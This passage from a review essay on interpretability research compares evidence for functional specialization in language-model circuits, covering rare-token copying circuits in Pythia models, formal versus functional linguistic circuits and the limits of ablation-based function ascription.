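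Prince and colleagues nevertheless want the field to move on to causal tests, and they give an example of what encoding can miss. They used one layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, to predict the responses of a face-selective region in a person's brain. One regression spread its weights freely over the layer's units, and the other allowed only a sparse set of positive weights. Both predicted the responses to 1,000 new images about equally well. The researchers then removed the 1% of units with the largest weights in each regression and measured how much AlexNet's accuracy fell on each of 1,000 image categories. Across the categories, the drops in accuracy from the two removals correlated at only 0.149.

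Good prediction therefore doesn't identify the units that matter. Part of the mismatch may be statistical, because the first kind of regression spreads weight across units that carry similar information, which makes its top 1% somewhat arbitrary. The experiment also can't show which regression describes the brain more accurately, because it includes no comparison with actual brain damage.

### Selective harm and what a part is for

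Many researchers treat selective harm under ablation as the evidence that counts, whatever a part's activations look like.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026), in *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, object to how researchers have applied this standard. They mainly criticize a study in which AlKhamissi and colleagues removed "language units" selected for responding more to sentences than to made-up words. Some neurons in language models have activations up to 20 times as large as those of others in their layer, and just rounding their values can ruin a model's performance. Hanna and colleagues argue that a search for large activation differences tends to pick out these neurons, so the damage from removing them may have little to do with language. The objection is weaker if researchers measure each difference relative to the unit's own variability,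 because multiplying a unit's activations by 20 would then leave its rank unchanged.

Even a clean selective deficit doesn't show what the part does. *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions* (Mace, 2025) examines this problem in neuroscience. In one experiment, researchers recorded which cells in a mouse's dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, were active in a new place. They reactivated those cells while the mouse received shocks somewhere else. The mouse later froze in the first place, where it had not been shocked, and the researchers concluded that the cells stored a memory of that place. Mace counts at least six functions that fit the result, including storing the whole memory, storing part of it, and holding an index to a memory stored in the cortex. The researchers favoured storage partly because earlier work had located memories in that region.

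Mace recommends "subtractive analysis", which compares a few candidate functions by changing the task or the timing of the intervention. Bernier and others used it in 2017 to study the dentate gyrus. Inhibiting this region while mice received shocks in one place impaired learning, but inhibiting it when they returned there did not prevent recall. The researchers then added a similar but harmless place. With the dentate gyrus inhibited, mice that had never visited the harmless place froze there more than controls did, and mice that already knew it froze less in the dangerous place. These results suggested that the dentate gyrus has the narrower role of telling similar places apart.

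According to Mace, neuroscientists can't hold the rest of a brain circuit fixed while they change one part, and too many possible functions fit each result. Language models largely remove the first problem, because a researcher can fix every other component at a recorded value. The second problem remains. For example, the plateau neurons that Liu and colleagues found might serve rare tokens in particular, adjust the scores of all tokens by their base rates, or regulate confidence. A subtractive test of these possibilities would compare rare words with equally unexpected common ones.

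### Transfer between conditions

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that a structural difference between circuits should count as evidence of specialization only if the circuits also fail on each other's inputs. They tested each of their 75 copying circuits on all five conditions. The last two columns below group the two rarer bands and the two more common bands.

| Model | Own condition | Other conditions | Rare-token circuits on common tokens | Common-token circuits on rare tokens |
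|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 42% | 39% | 43.1% | 29.3% |
| Pythia-160m | 92% | 90% | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 96% | 95% | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| Pythia-1b | 93% | 90% | 92.5% | 83.4% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 88% | 86% | 92.1% | 71.7% |

On average, a circuit loses only one to three points on other conditions. But in the small transformers that learned both to copy and to recall a table, circuits scored 99.9% on their own rule and 57.7% on the other, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50%. The transfer test can therefore detect two completely separate mechanisms.

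However, the averages hide an asymmetry. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for common tokens do much worse on rare tokens than circuits for rare tokens do on common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the rare-token circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the common-token ones. Results from their second task, choosing between "is" and "are", support this explanation, since circuits for rarer nouns were not consistently larger there and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

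Copying rare tokens takes more edges than copying common ones, but circuit size alone doesn't show why. Rare tokens could require extra mechanisms, or the model's preference for the right token could be less secure. To help tell which, researchers could enlarge the common-token circuits to the same number of edges, using only common tokens to choose the additions. If the enlarged circuits handled rare tokens well, extra mechanisms would be unlikely.

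Transfer can also look better than it should because ACDC keeps or removes an edge at every token position at once. If rare and common tokens used the same edge at different positions, each circuit would still work on the other's prompts. In an additional check, the positions where shared edges were used differed slightly more between bands than between repeated draws.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also added edges found in only one condition to the universal core and measured the gain in accuracy. They report that the gain for other bands was 81% to 97% as large as the gain for the edges' own band.

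| Model | Gap between core and full circuit | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.12 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.30 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.45 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.51 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.76 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

In every model, the gain on the circuit's own band is roughly the entire gap. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that edges found in only one condition contribute negligibly. They probably added all of a circuit's edges outside the universal core, including those shared with up to three other conditions. The core plus these edges is the full circuit, so the percentages would restate the first table on another scale. For Pythia-1.4b, whose core scores 12%, (86 − 12) / (88 − 12) gives the reported 97%.

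Better evidence comes from the shared core, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions. In the four larger models, it recovers at least 99% of the gap between the universal core and the full circuit. The shared core excludes edges found only in the two rarer bands, so copying rare tokens evidently requires few such edges. The test is less strict about edges used only for common tokens. Those tokens dominate the control condition, so an edge found there and in the two more common bands would count as shared.

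### From "do not correspond" to "no reliable evidence"

The abstract of the first version of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* says that the structural differences "do not correspond to functional differences". The revised abstract claims only "no reliable evidence" for functional differences. This is a weaker claim, because it can be true even if a study is too noisy to find a difference, whereas showing that the circuits do the same thing takes precise measurements.

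Circuits do better on their own band by a small margin, 0.016 to 0.029, which is statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to resample ablation, because it vanishes when they replace signals with zeros and is no longer significant when they use averages. Subtracting the gains they report for each method gives the following advantages.

| Model | Resample | Zero | Mean |
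|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.022 | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.016 | −0.001 | 0.068 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.069 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.048 |

In the three largest models, adding the edges under zero ablation raised accuracy by at most 0.004 on any band, which was too little for an advantage to show. With mean ablation, the advantage in those models is two to four times as large as with resampling, but it is not significant because the results vary more. Bayat Makou and colleagues correctly note about their second task, where only Pythia-410m showed a significant advantage (0.019), that a result can be significant under one intervention and not another without the two interventions disagreeing.

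The advantage may come from the particular words in each band rather than their frequency, as may the small gaps in overlap between bands. The data therefore support a small advantage with an unknown cause, which fits the revised wording better than the original.

The first version leaves the band of rarest tokens out of circuit discovery. The revision adds 15 circuits for that band, without matching word lengths. In the three largest models, these circuits kept more accuracy on the other bands than the other bands' circuits kept on the rarest tokens. The two smallest models did not show this pattern. The revision also covers the "is" or "are" task and the two-rule transformers, neither of which the first version's introduction and methods mention.

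The revision keeps the stronger wording in places, including its conclusion, but its limitations section makes the narrower claim that "structural divergence alone is insufficient evidence for specialization". The repeated searches and transfer tests support that narrower claim well.

### Two readings of the rare-token neurons

Evidence at one level of description may reveal little about another. In Saha and colleagues' tanh networks, for instance, removing single neurons revealed no separation between two tasks, but removing combinations of neurons did. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite the biologist Denis Noble's view that no level of causation is privileged, yet recommend testing circuits edge by edge as the main standard. This makes sense for claims about edges, since a test that restores whole components can't show whether the selected edges are enough, but that doesn't make edges the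 right level for every claim. If the verdict can vary with the level, researchers can choose whichever level gives the answer they want, so they should specify the level before they see the results.

Much of the apparent conflict over the plateau neurons arises because one paper describes specialization among neurons and the other describes circuits. Liu and colleagues call the neurons "distributed specialization" for rare tokens. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite the same research as independent support for their conclusion that models don't use different circuits for rare and common tokens.

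| Question | Liu and colleagues | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Do rare tokens have their own route through the model? | No evidence of one | No evidence of one in copying |
| Do some MLP neurons matter more for rare tokens? | Yes | Not tested |
| What would count as specialization? | Neurons with unusual influence on rare tokens, even in a shared layer | Poor transfer, harm specific to one band and distinct causal pathways |

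The two groups agree that rare tokens have no module of their own. The first group's definition of "specialized" can include a shared layer, while the second group's generally doesn't, so this part of their disagreement is about what the word means.

The circuit study can't establish whether some neurons specialize in rare tokens, because ACDC treats each MLP as one component, and an edge from an MLP carries the combined output of all its neurons. If 70 neurons in the last MLP worked only on rare tokens, circuits for rare and common tokens could both contain that MLP and the same edges. The search also can't detect an adjustment that depends only on rarity. The circuit results are therefore compatible with specialized neurons, and such neurons might even explain why late MLPs contribute slightly more to rare answers.

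Liu and colleagues' results don't settle the question either, because their influence measure is biased toward unexpected tokens. Removing the plateau neurons during the copying task would connect the two lines of research. If accuracy fell more on rare tokens than on common ones that started with the same lead, both groups would have evidence of selective reliance, though they might still disagree about what to call it.

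A component shared by two circuits may not do the same work in both. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Franco and others in which the same attention head kept its general role across differently worded prompts but carried different internal signals. Comparing only lists of components or edges would not reveal this difference.

### Circuits for grammar and for reasoning

Hanna and colleagues got different results when they compared the same circuits using two measures of similarity. They wanted to know whether language models separate formal language skills, such as grammar, from functional ones, such as reasoning and factual knowledge. Studies of the human brain suggest that a distinct network handles the formal skills.

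They chose five formal tasks, including verb agreement and forming the plural of made-up words, and five functional ones, including comparing years and naming capitals. For each task they searched for circuits in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 examples and ranking edges with EAP-IG. They kept the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of at least 85%, where

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

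Here m is the full model's score on the task, m_∅ is its score on corrupted prompts, and m_C is its score when only the circuit receives clean signals. In the paper's example, a model scores the correct plural "trults" 3.51 higher than "trult". This difference is −2.41 on the corrupted prompt and 3.29 with the circuit alone clean, so F is 5.70 / 5.92, or 0.96.

If formal skills had their own network, formal circuits should overlap with one another and not with functional ones. They should also work on one another's tasks, which the researchers call cross-task faithfulness. These are the medians across pairs of tasks, including a reversed version of the capitals task:

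| Pair of tasks | Overlap of edges (Jaccard index) | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

Formal circuits overlap little with functional circuits, and barely more with each other. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the models have no single formal network in this sense. They got similar results, in the one model they tested, when they rewrote the functional tasks without ordinary sentences, such as using "1842 < 18" to compare years.

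The low overlap between formal tasks is weaker evidence than it seems, because differences in circuit size limit how high the overlap can be. The average circuit for choosing "he" or "she" contains 0.40% of a model's edges, and the one for naming categories ("Roses are a type of") contains 4.75%. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their Jaccard index would be only 0.08. Across all pairs, the median maximum is about 0.33 for two formal tasks and 0.46 for a formal and a functional task. The measured overlap is nearly half of the maximum for formal pairs and about a quarter for mixed pairs. This correction is rough, because it uses sizes averaged over the five models, but it suggests that formal tasks share more with one another than with functional tasks. Hanna and colleagues also measured how much of one circuit another contains, which is less affected by size differences,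 and by that measure the formal tasks mostly grouped together.

Every circuit included every MLP, and 69% of the edges shared by all circuits ran from one MLP to another. Leaving out all the shared edges cut circuit sizes by at least half but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

Cross-task faithfulness separated formal from functional tasks more clearly. When the researchers clustered tasks by which circuits performed them best, all five formal tasks fell into one group and no functional task joined them. But the median faithfulness between formal tasks was 0.11, so a formal circuit typically recovers only 11% of the model's performance on another formal task. These circuits mostly fail on other tasks, though less badly within their own group, whereas the frequency circuits lose a few points of accuracy on other bands.

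The grouping was even clearer for circuits made of whole components or single neurons. These circuits are much larger (those made of whole components average about a quarter of the model), and including a component amounts to including all of its outgoing edges. This makes the test permissive, like the one that made the universal core in Pythia-1.4b look almost sufficient. But a permissive test would tend to raise scores on any task, so it doesn't obviously explain why formal circuits do better specifically on formal tasks.

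Hanna and colleagues defend cross-task faithfulness because counting shared edges gives trivial and crucial edges the same weight, whereas a circuit that lacks crucial edges performs badly. Low overlap suggests that two tasks rely on different edges, while high cross-task faithfulness would show that the edges for one task are enough for the other. Both can be true if a task has more than one workable circuit. Hanna and colleagues suggest that formal tasks draw on a broad pool of mechanisms in various combinations.

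### Claims about classes of explanations

If several circuits can perform a task, calling one of them "the mechanism" is an overstatement. Hanna and colleagues cite an argument that a module must be both necessary and sufficient for its function, so finding several sufficient circuits counts against modularity. Méloux and colleagues found dozens of perfect circuits in tiny networks, which raised a similar concern that explanations may not be unique. On this view, researchers should report which explanations pass their tests and what those explanations have in common.

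For circuit searches, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three extractions per condition, or at least five for models with a billion or more parameters, and keeping only the edges that appear in most of them. Combining extractions this way raised accuracy by about five percentage points in their study. They also propose methods that estimate a distribution over circuits.

A critic could object that grouping circuits into classes makes it too easy to avoid a definite answer. Two circuits can also belong to the same class only because the test was too crude to distinguish them. For example, circuits with equal accuracy on copying prompts might behave differently on ordinary text, and the intact model might use only one of them.

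But a class can still support a definite conclusion. In the earlier three-neuron example, a range of networks still give correct answers when either h1 or h2 alone is removed, and every network in that range uses both routes.
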